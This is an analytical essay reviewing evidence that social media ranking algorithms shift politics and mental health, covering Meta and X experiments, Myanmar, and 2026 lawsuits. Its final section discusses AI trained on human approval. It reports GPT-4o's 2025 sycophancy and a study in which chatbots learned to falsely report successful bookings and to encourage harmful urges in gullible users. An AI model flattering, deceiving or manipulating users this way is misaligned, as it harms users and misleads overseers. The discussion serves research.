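During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. From 24 September to 23 December, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group a reverse-chronological feed and left the others with the ranked one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). People with the chronological feed saw a different amount of political content and used the platforms less, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

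*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that reduced how much people saw from sources on their own political side. Guess led another that removed reshared posts. Neither experiment changed political attitudes. Grossmann (2023) introduced an interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, by suggesting that Americans may not be able to blame the algorithm for their polarization.

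In the chronological-feed experiment, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the algorithm seemed to protect people from bad information. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, which the original article did not report. Using a separate set of Meta's data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent between 3 November 2020 and early March 2021.

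If both teams had measured the same thing over the same dates, undoing that 24 percent fall would cut the algorithm's apparent advantage from 41 percent to about 22 percent. But Guess and colleagues counted posts from users whom others had repeatedly reported, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual accuracy, and the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment. A wave of false stories about the election may also have hidden some of the changes' effect, in which case 24 percent understates it.

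Other evidence supports the suspicion that the experiment took place when the algorithm was unusually good. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes research by Bandy and Diakopoulos, who used browsing data from the 2020 election. They found that Facebook's algorithm increased the reach of low-quality publishers overall, and that changes to the algorithm reduced visits to those publishers.

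In Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, but had no right to approve it before publication.

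The dispute weakens the claim about misinformation most. It also leaves some doubt about polarization, because the ranked feed used for comparison may have been milder than usual. Researchers independent of Meta have since repeated the test on another platform.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The final sample had 4,965 people. About three-quarters of them had been using the ranked feed before the experiment, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm off among those users and of switching it on among the rest.

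Switching the algorithmic feed off moved users' opinions on policy and current events by an insignificant 0.02 standard deviations, which agrees with the Meta result. Switching it on moved them 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25 percent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed, and 41 percent had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33 percent. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly changing, but the sample was too small to say reliably which groups had moved.

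Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization. The estimates for both were close to zero and fairly precise.

To look for an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in each kind of feed from several hundred participants. The ranked feed contained about 20 percent more conservative posts than the chronological one and 27 percent more posts from political activists, but 58 percent fewer from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed also began to follow new accounts. At the end of the experiment, about 12 percent of them followed conservative accounts, compared with 8 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

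This may be why switching the algorithm off has so little effect. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years has already followed many of the accounts it suggested, and those accounts keep filling the chronological feed. Conservative accounts' share of the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher among people the researchers had moved to the ranked feed than among those who had never switched. If the same thing happened on Facebook, the Meta experiments measured what remained after the algorithm was switched off rather than the effect it originally had.

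The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from everyone else in ways the survey missed, and they may react differently to a ranked feed. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, and the difference remained, but they could not adjust for personality. The group for whom switching on the ranked feed was a change included only about 1,200 people.

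The new follows are the most interesting result for Russell's claim, because a follow is a choice about what to see. Someone who starts following a conservative activist may have acquired a new taste, or the ranked feed may have shown a conservative reader an activist they would have liked anyway. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to offer both groups the same unfamiliar accounts at the end and compare what they chose.

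The experiment also did not show that X's algorithm had aimed at political change. Posts in the ranked feed had received nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. An algorithm that simply favoured popular posts would have promoted conservative ones if those were popular at the time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, likewise describes the change in attitudes as a possible by-product of ranking for attention. He thinks the same method could favour other politics in other countries. Gauthier and colleagues also note that such effects depend on what a platform's owner wants. An owner's deliberate choice to shift users' politics would differ from an algorithm discovering how to do so.

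### Experiments that changed the ranking itself

Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried a more precise approach in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that sent each feed to a language model as it loaded. The model checked posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic expression, such as support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

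After three days of observation, Piccardi and colleagues moved these posts far down some participants' feeds for a week, which cut exposure by 91 percent. Other participants saw 23 percent more of them. Each group had a control group that kept its ordinary feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Anger and sadness also rose and fell with exposure while people were reading, but the researchers found no significant emotional difference afterwards.

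So the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents, at least for a few days, though the true increase in warmth could plausibly have been as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4. The researchers also found that hostile political posts did not receive more engagement than moderate ones. If that holds generally, an algorithm could increase engagement by showing people more politics, but not by favouring the most hostile kind.

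In the longest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for researchers to submit ranking algorithms that might do some social good, then selected three and added two of their own. The study included 9,386 people and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension applied the algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X for randomly chosen participants, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. One algorithm added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum, and another promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts while demoting insults and outrage. A third promoted constructive posts without demoting hostile ones, a fourth challenged stereotypes about each party, and a fifth replaced political posts with ones that both sides would probably value.

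Taken together, the five algorithms reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other fell by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. The estimated effect of each algorithm was a reduction in polarization, but only the first two had statistically significant effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

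An effect of 0.03 standard deviations is very small. Stray and colleagues argue that it understates what a platform could achieve, because their extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media, and because writers and politicians had no reason to change what they posted. Both points are reasonable, but the second is a prediction that the experiment did not test.

Their results on time spent are awkward for the idea that feeds have learned to hold people by making them hostile. With a gentler ranking, active time per user fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit, by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If the gentler ranking made people stay longer, X's own algorithm had not found the ranking that kept them there longest. That is hard to reconcile with the powerful optimiser in Russell's account, unless X was trying to maximise something else.

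The evidence on YouTube, Russell's own example, supports him less than his account would suggest. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on video recommendations and reported the finding in their title, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Stray and colleagues class this work with studies of simulated platforms and warn that such results may not hold where people choose what to watch in everyday life. A short trial is also a poor test of a process that Russell thinks happens gradually, over many recommendations.

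### What weeks of testing leave out

All these trials were short compared with the time people spend on social media. The effect on X was 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. Nothing in the data suggests that it would continue at that rate, which would produce an enormous political shift of 0.9 standard deviations in a year. Most of the change may come in the first few weeks, when people find new accounts to follow, and it may fade later. In comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain, Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid says that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or weakens.

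Gauthier and colleagues also recruited only people who were already active on X, and the participants' average age was about 50. The results therefore can't show how a ranked feed affects a 14-year-old who has never used any other kind.

Some evidence suggests that leaving a platform has a larger effect than changing its feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. Giving up Facebook also removes the accounts a person has collected over the years, which fits Gauthier and colleagues' explanation for the results on X. But it removes friends' posts, advertisements and arguments in the comments as well, so the ranking algorithm may not explain the drop in polarization.

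The experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone else's stayed the same. If ranking leads politicians and journalists to write more aggressively, people in both the treatment and control groups will see that writing, so comparing the groups will not reveal its effect. Milli and colleagues, who audited Twitter's feed, criticize the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook for this reason. The effect on a whole society could therefore be much larger than the sum of the effects on individuals.

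Long-term trends alone cannot show whether feeds change what users want and believe. Stray and colleagues put the rise in American affective polarization at about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades. That rise began well before Facebook existed, so feeds cannot have started it, although they may have added to it since.

Researchers could better test Russell's claim by randomly assigning new users to ranked or chronological feeds, following them for years, and then offering everyone the same choice of posts. If people from the ranked feeds chose differently, the feeds would have changed what they wanted. To find out whether changing users had helped the algorithm meet its training objective, researchers would also need to know that objective and have a record of the posts the algorithm had not shown.

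## The harm traced to feeds and the company decisions behind it

The most serious accusations against feeds concern mass killing and mental illness rather than shifts in political opinion. Harari blames Facebook's algorithm for contributing to the violence in Myanmar, and Harris blames feeds for a generation's anxiety and depression. The killings happened, and teenage depression rose. But even without ranking posts, a platform can do damage by connecting people who could not reach one another before, carrying what they post, or taking up hours of their day. The comparison with AI therefore depends mostly on how much of the damage came from ranking.

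### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. They killed thousands of people, burned hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that the military was the main perpetrator and that prosecutors should investigate its commanders for genocide.

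The mission also criticised Facebook, which for most users in Myanmar was the whole internet. Its members had earlier described social media's role as "determining", according to TIME's *U.N. Fact Finders Say Facebook Played a ‘Determining’ Role in Violence*. In their written report, they called the role "significant" and asked for an independent inquiry into how far Facebook posts had led to actual violence. The mission had little doubt that online hatred contributed, but did not try to say how much.

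The clearest contribution came from Myanmar's military. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that hundreds of soldiers had run fake accounts, news pages and celebrity pages for about five years, posting inflammatory material when most people were online. By the end of 2017, the commander-in-chief's two official pages had over 1.3 million and 2.7 million followers. Officers had chosen the message and built the audience, so the campaign did not depend on an algorithm selecting hateful posts because they attract attention. Followers would have received the posts in a chronological feed too. The army had also driven roughly 200,000 Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, long before Facebook existed.

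Facebook did very little to remove the posts. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, who worked in Dublin. The company told American legislators in June 2018 that it had added dozens more, but a journalistic investigation cited by Amnesty counted only five that April, for 18 million users. One Rohingya teacher told Amnesty that he had reported hateful posts more than 100 times without result. Staff of the UN mission reported four times a post that called a human rights defender a traitor and drew comments urging people to kill him, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rules. Facebook took it down weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact at the company, but at least 16 copies were still circulating months afterwards.

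The evidence on ranking is thinner. Amnesty argues that Facebook's algorithms actively spread hatred of the Rohingya, relying partly on documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Several of the strongest passages it quotes date from 2019 and describe the platform as a whole. One from 2016, before the worst violence, says that "[o]ur recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. This is damning evidence that the company knew about the problem, but it does not show what the algorithms recommended to people in Myanmar.

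In July 2014, a false rape accusation on Facebook set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Facebook then supported a peace campaign by releasing stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could add to hateful posts. An activist involved in the campaign told Amnesty that the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign of enjoyment and showed the post to more people. One would expect this fault in a formula with no term for disapproval, but the account rests on an activist's observation, and only Facebook's data could confirm it.

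In January 2018, months after the worst killings, Facebook announced the ranking formula that favoured comments and reshares. Critics sometimes blame that formula for the violence, but any accusation about 2017 has to concern the earlier ranking, which already counted an angry reaction as five likes.

Facebook commissioned its own inquiry from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. For *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people there and interviewed Facebook employees. BSR blamed a minority of users who exploited the platform, in a country with weak laws, deep prejudice and little experience of the internet. It wrote that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". The assessment was not an audit, and its scope did not include judging how well Facebook applied its own policies. Its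 main recommendations concern moderation, staffing and public reporting. The closest any of them comes to addressing how Facebook ranks posts is a suggestion that the company study how hate speech spreads. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the result anodyne. When Facebook published the assessment, it conceded that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

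Propaganda can increase killing even when no algorithm ranks it. A study of the 1994 Rwandan genocide, cited by Amnesty, estimated that killings were 65 to 77 percent higher in villages that could receive a hate radio station than in those that could not. The station sent every listener the same broadcast. The finding makes it more believable that Facebook posts contributed to violence, but it also makes an algorithm less necessary to explain how.

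To separate the causes, researchers would need to know how many people saw each hateful post because they followed its author, how many because a friend shared it, and how many because the software placed it high in their feed. The UN mission asked Facebook for figures on hate speech in Myanmar, but the company could not provide them. Meta later told Amnesty that it could not discuss the period before 2017 because of lawsuits. Ranking probably widened the audience for anti-Rohingya posts, but there is not enough public evidence to say by how much. Harari's account therefore overstates the software's role.

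The case against the company's managers is much stronger. Activists warned Meta repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, and several travelled to its California headquarters to say that it risked contributing to genocide. They asked for changes within its power, such as more Burmese speakers and a faster way to report emergencies.

### What happens when people quit

Depression and anxiety among American teenagers rose steeply from about 2012, as smartphones became common. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media are the main cause. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book for *Nature*, replied that most studies find weak correlations or none, and that young people who are already unwell may use social media more.

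Researchers can avoid that objection by running experiments in which they choose at random who stays on a platform. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants who did so freed up about an hour a day and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than a control group on an index of well-being.

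Allcott and other researchers ran a much larger version before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041. An effect of 0.06 is hard to notice in everyday life. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had quit for longer would feel better about 52 times out of 100, compared with 50 if quitting did nothing.

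All the participants were adults, although an exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect. As with the effect of quitting on polarization, these experiments cannot separate the effect of the ranked feed from the effect of everything else people gave up, including about an hour of screen time a day.

Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time in 2004 and 2005, before it introduced the News Feed in September 2006, so researchers can study its early effects without a ranked feed. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students' answers to health surveys at colleges that had Facebook with those at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they put at about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They suspected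 the cause was that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers.

A shift of that size matters more for a population than for an individual. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and one student in ten is above the threshold for a serious problem. If everyone's score worsens by 0.085 standard deviations, the share above the threshold rises to about 11.6 percent, which is about 16 more students in every thousand.

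The best evidence that social media damages young people's mental health comes from a time before ranked feeds, so engagement ranking cannot have caused the harm that Braghieri and colleagues measured. That harm was about as large as the benefit that adults later got from quitting. But the studies cover different people and use different scales, so ranking may well have added to the harm since, for instance by keeping teenagers on the app for longer or showing an anxious girl more videos about dieting.

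Reviews of the whole field are more cautious. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The committee accepted that some uses could hurt some teenagers and asked for better data from the companies. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06.

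Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge object that such averages mix social media with television and girls with boys, and that the correlation is larger for girls who use social media heavily. Haidt adds that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online, whereas a whole school that quit together might be better off. The college study partly addresses that concern, because whole campuses gained access at once and the estimated effect was still small on average. Overall, the evidence suggests that social media does modest harm to the average young user and possibly serious harm to some, but it does not support the claim that ranking algorithms produced the rise in teenage depression.

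### Meta's unpublished study

In a November 2025 court filing, American school districts suing Meta described an experiment the company had never published. In 2020, under the name Project Mercury, Meta and the research firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. Those who did reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. According to the filing, Meta cancelled further work and told staff that hostile news coverage had influenced the participants. One researcher objected that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would look like the tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

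Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That objection has some merit, because people who quit Facebook for a study know they have quit and may expect to feel better. But the published deactivation experiments have the same problem, and Meta could have released its results with that warning. Outsiders cannot check the size of the effect, and the company's opponents wrote the filing. Since the reported findings agree with the published ones, we learn more from them about Meta's conduct than about mental health.

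The best-known sentence in the Haugen documents is a claim on a 2019 slide that Instagram made body image issues worse "for one in three teen girls". The figure came from asking girls who already had such problems what they thought had affected them. Meta replied that for most other problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. A survey of opinions cannot establish what caused the girls' distress, but it should have given managers a reason to find out.

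### What Facebook's managers did with the warnings

Facebook's 2018 ranking change is the best-documented case of managers being told that a formula was doing harm. Hagey and Horwitz reported on the argument inside the company, where data scientists wrote that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. By 2019, staff were passing on complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80 percent negative, and blamed the algorithm.

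In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, took Zuckerberg several proposals, including one to stop giving extra weight to posts that the software predicted long chains of people would reshare. Stepanov told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing the idea but did not want to apply it broadly, and that Facebook would not launch it if it significantly reduced "meaningful social interactions", the metric behind the 2018 formula. In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

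Zuckerberg was therefore judging a remedy by its effect on the metric his researchers had called harmful. Facebook's executives believed the metric reflected something users valued, so they saw a fall in it as a loss. Such a belief can keep a badly chosen metric in use even when people have doubts about it.

Facebook defended the change by saying that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system, and that it employed teams to deal with the consequences. It did act on some of its staff's advice, and cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. An employee who wanted to expose the company leaked the papers, which may over-represent researchers who lost arguments. Even so, Facebook does not dispute that its staff raised the problem early. The people who could change the formula knew about the criticism and chose to keep most of the formula.

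### The verdicts of 2026

For years no jury heard claims of this kind. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects American platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers for young people sued over the companies' failure to warn and the design of the apps, including autoplaying videos and endless feeds. State governments relied on consumer-protection and public-nuisance laws.

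In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman known in court as K.G.M. $6 million. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial. That month a New Mexico jury also ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms.

| Date (2026) | Case | Outcome | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
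| March | K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $6 million for negligence | Judge upheld the verdict in June; Meta appealed in July |
| March | New Mexico against Meta, consumer protection | $375 million | Second phase before a judge |
| August | New Mexico against Meta, public nuisance | $567 million and safety measures for five years | Meta said it would appeal |
| August | States against Meta, federal court in California | Settlement of $17 billion to $18 billion | Florida and New Mexico stayed out |
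| October | New Mexico against Meta, statements on privacy and hate speech | $25 billion | Meta said it would appeal |
| October–November | Two teenagers against Meta and Snap, Los Angeles | Settled during jury selection | No verdict |

Meta and YouTube asked the Los Angeles judge for a new trial or a judgment in their favour, as *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports. The judge refused on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed the following month, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports.

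No other jury has yet decided whether a platform injured a particular young person. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) reports that a case due for trial in August ended when three companies settled and the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta. In the next case, Meta settled with both plaintiffs by 30 October, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap did so the following Monday. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Meta paid the two teenagers a total of $7 million, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. About 9,800 similar cases are pending.

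Reports differ on the size of the settlement with the states. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put it at $17.1 billion, while The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) gives a figure of up to $18 billion. Morris adds that Meta will pay over ten years and withhold $5.3 billion unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements. That condition suggests Meta did not want to restrict its own apps while its competitors left theirs unchanged.

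The $25 billion order in October concerned deceptive statements and had little to do with teenagers. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that Judge Francis Mathew identified 26 such statements about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and related matters, made over more than 11 years. He found that Facebook had kept making promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. The law allowed a penalty of nearly $219.5 billion, which he reduced.

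### What a jury's finding says about causes

The Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and YouTube had harmed K.G.M. It did not have to decide how often their apps harm teenagers, or whether she would have been healthier with the same videos in chronological order. A civil jury decides which side's account is more likely to be true on the evidence the lawyers present, and in California nine of the twelve jurors are enough. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, so there may have been other important causes.

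Her verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the experiments. An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone would be very slightly happier without Facebook, or that six people in a hundred would improve by a full standard deviation and the rest would not change. If that strongly affected minority exists, lawyers choose their clients from it, and a jury hears about one of them in detail. But one badly harmed plaintiff cannot show that feeds caused a national rise in depression.

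The New Mexico penalties are an even worse guide to the amount of harm. The March jury reached $375 million by counting 75,000 violations and applying the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. In the October case, Meta's lawyer complained that the state had never shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. If he is right, the $25 billion figure reflects only how often the company deceived people and how severely the law punishes deception.

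The August ruling comes closest to the claim that a bad objective caused the harm. After three weeks of testimony, Judge Bryan Biedscheid wrote that the "purpose and effect" of Meta's platforms was to optimise engagement, including in ways that harmed teenagers. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) reports that he compared Meta to a factory and the harm to pollution. His finding also covered sexual predators who used the platforms to contact children, which is mainly a matter of access. He did not separate the harm caused by ranking from the rest, and the law did not require him to.

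Courts are well placed to find out what a company knew because they can force it to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath, which no outside scientist can do. For the argument about AI, the trials therefore add more to the evidence that firms disregard warnings than to the evidence that ranking algorithms cause illness. The settlements add little to either, because a company may pay to avoid the risk of losing.

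### From the first warning to the first penalty

According to Amnesty, internal studies first linked Facebook's algorithms to possible real-world harm in 2012. The first verdicts for harm to users came 14 years later, in March 2026. That is the longest defensible gap, because the early studies covered risks in general and the verdicts concerned young people. The gap is about seven years if counted from the 2019 slide on body image, and about six if counted from Project Mercury. Regulators had punished Facebook earlier over privacy, most notably with a $5 billion penalty in 2019, but not for its feeds' effects on people.

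Facebook acted faster than the courts but was still usually slow. It took about four years after the Mandalay riots to ban Myanmar's military leaders and hire large numbers of Burmese speakers, and by then the killings were over. Its ranking system kept giving some weight to the angry reaction for more than two and a half years after the 2018 change.

Meta's emergency changes around the 2020 election showed that its engineers could alter the feed quickly when managers wanted them to. Managers had less reason to hurry when a change would reduce engagement and the people harmed were refugees in Bangladesh or teenagers whose distress might have had other causes. Scientific uncertainty gave managers both a legitimate reason and an excuse to wait, and much of that uncertainty persisted because Meta held the data.

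The penalties have not yet corrected how the feeds rank posts either. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that Judge Biedscheid repeatedly cited Section 230 and constitutional free-speech protections as reasons he could not order changes to Meta's algorithm, endless scrolling or automatic videos. Instead, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, he set monthly limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, restricted notifications and tightened controls on adults who contact minors.

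## Whether newer AI repeats the failure

The fourth premise, that newer AI has the same faults as feeds, needs its own evidence, because developers train chatbots quite differently from how platforms build feeds. But developers who want good answers still have to train on something measurable, and for chatbots such as ChatGPT, part of that measure is whether people like the answer.

### Training on human approval

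Developers pretrain a language model, train it on examples of good answers, and then tune it with people's judgements. The standard method for this tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps.

First, the model writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.

Second, developers fit a reward model, a separate program that gives each answer *a* a score *r*(*a*). They assume that

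P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have the same score, the formula gives each an even chance of being the favourite. An answer that scores one point more than its rival should win 73 percent of the time, and one that scores three points more should win 95 percent. The fitting adjusts the scores until the formula makes the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

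Third, developers tune the language model to write answers that score highly. A model that chased the score alone might drift into odd text that the reward model had never seen and wrongly rated highly, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour:

objective = average *r* − β × (distance from the earlier model)

The distance measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed, and β sets how heavily that change counts.

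The proxy objective enters at the second step. Developers want true and useful answers, but the reward model predicts which of two answers a person would pick. People usually pick the true and useful one, but they do so less reliably when they cannot check a fact or when an answer flatters them. This proxy is closer to stated preference than to engagement because people are asked for a judgement, though nobody asks them later whether the advice worked.

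The third step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one. The reward model then scores flattery about 0.41 points higher. If the earlier model flattered people a fifth of the time and these are the only two possible answers, the objective is highest when the tuned model flatters them this often:

| Penalty weight β | Share of flattering answers |
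|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

With the lightest penalty, users get flattery nearly every time, even though four in ten raters disliked it. The numbers are invented, but the amplification follows from the formula. It amplifies good preferences equally, which is why the method produces helpful chatbots.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

AI companies combine several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and notes that their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The weights in Facebook's ranking formula similarly shaped which posts it promoted.

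On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was extremely sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It told a user who had jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI admitted that the model had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

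The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither statement gives details of how heavily each reward signal was weighted, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

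Automated tests before the release generally looked good, but none measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally and discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many candidate versions, and that users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off and opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy. Managers released it anyway because users had responded well.

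If managers repeatedly choose this way, they select for whatever brings people back, even if training never rewards return visits. Krueger and colleagues' second layer of training selected for high scorers in much the same way. The decision also resembles Zuckerberg's response to the April 2020 proposals, because in both cases a favourable metric outweighed specialists' doubts. However, the OpenAI managers had much less evidence of harm.

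OpenAI corrected this mistake quickly, within five days. By Sunday 27 April it had noticed the problem with the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

But the previous version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that the "last couple of" updates were too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI kept the late-March version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August, the company made GPT-5 the default instead, which validated users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Correcting the milder sycophancy therefore took more than four months, and Altman had begun receiving strange emails from captivated users in March.

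### Training on the approval of simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested what this kind of reward could do if a developer relied on it heavily (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They had other language models play users and rate the answers of a small, already safety-trained Meta model, then retrained it on those ratings until the scores stopped rising.

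In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users talked about harmful urges and approved of encouragement, so the chatbot learned to give it. The original model had seldom behaved in these ways, but the habits appeared after a few rounds of training.

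The researchers then made the second setting more realistic by having only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background details suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving everyone else sensible advice, which was the only way to get the most approval. This happened even when the background details did not say outright that the users were gullible.

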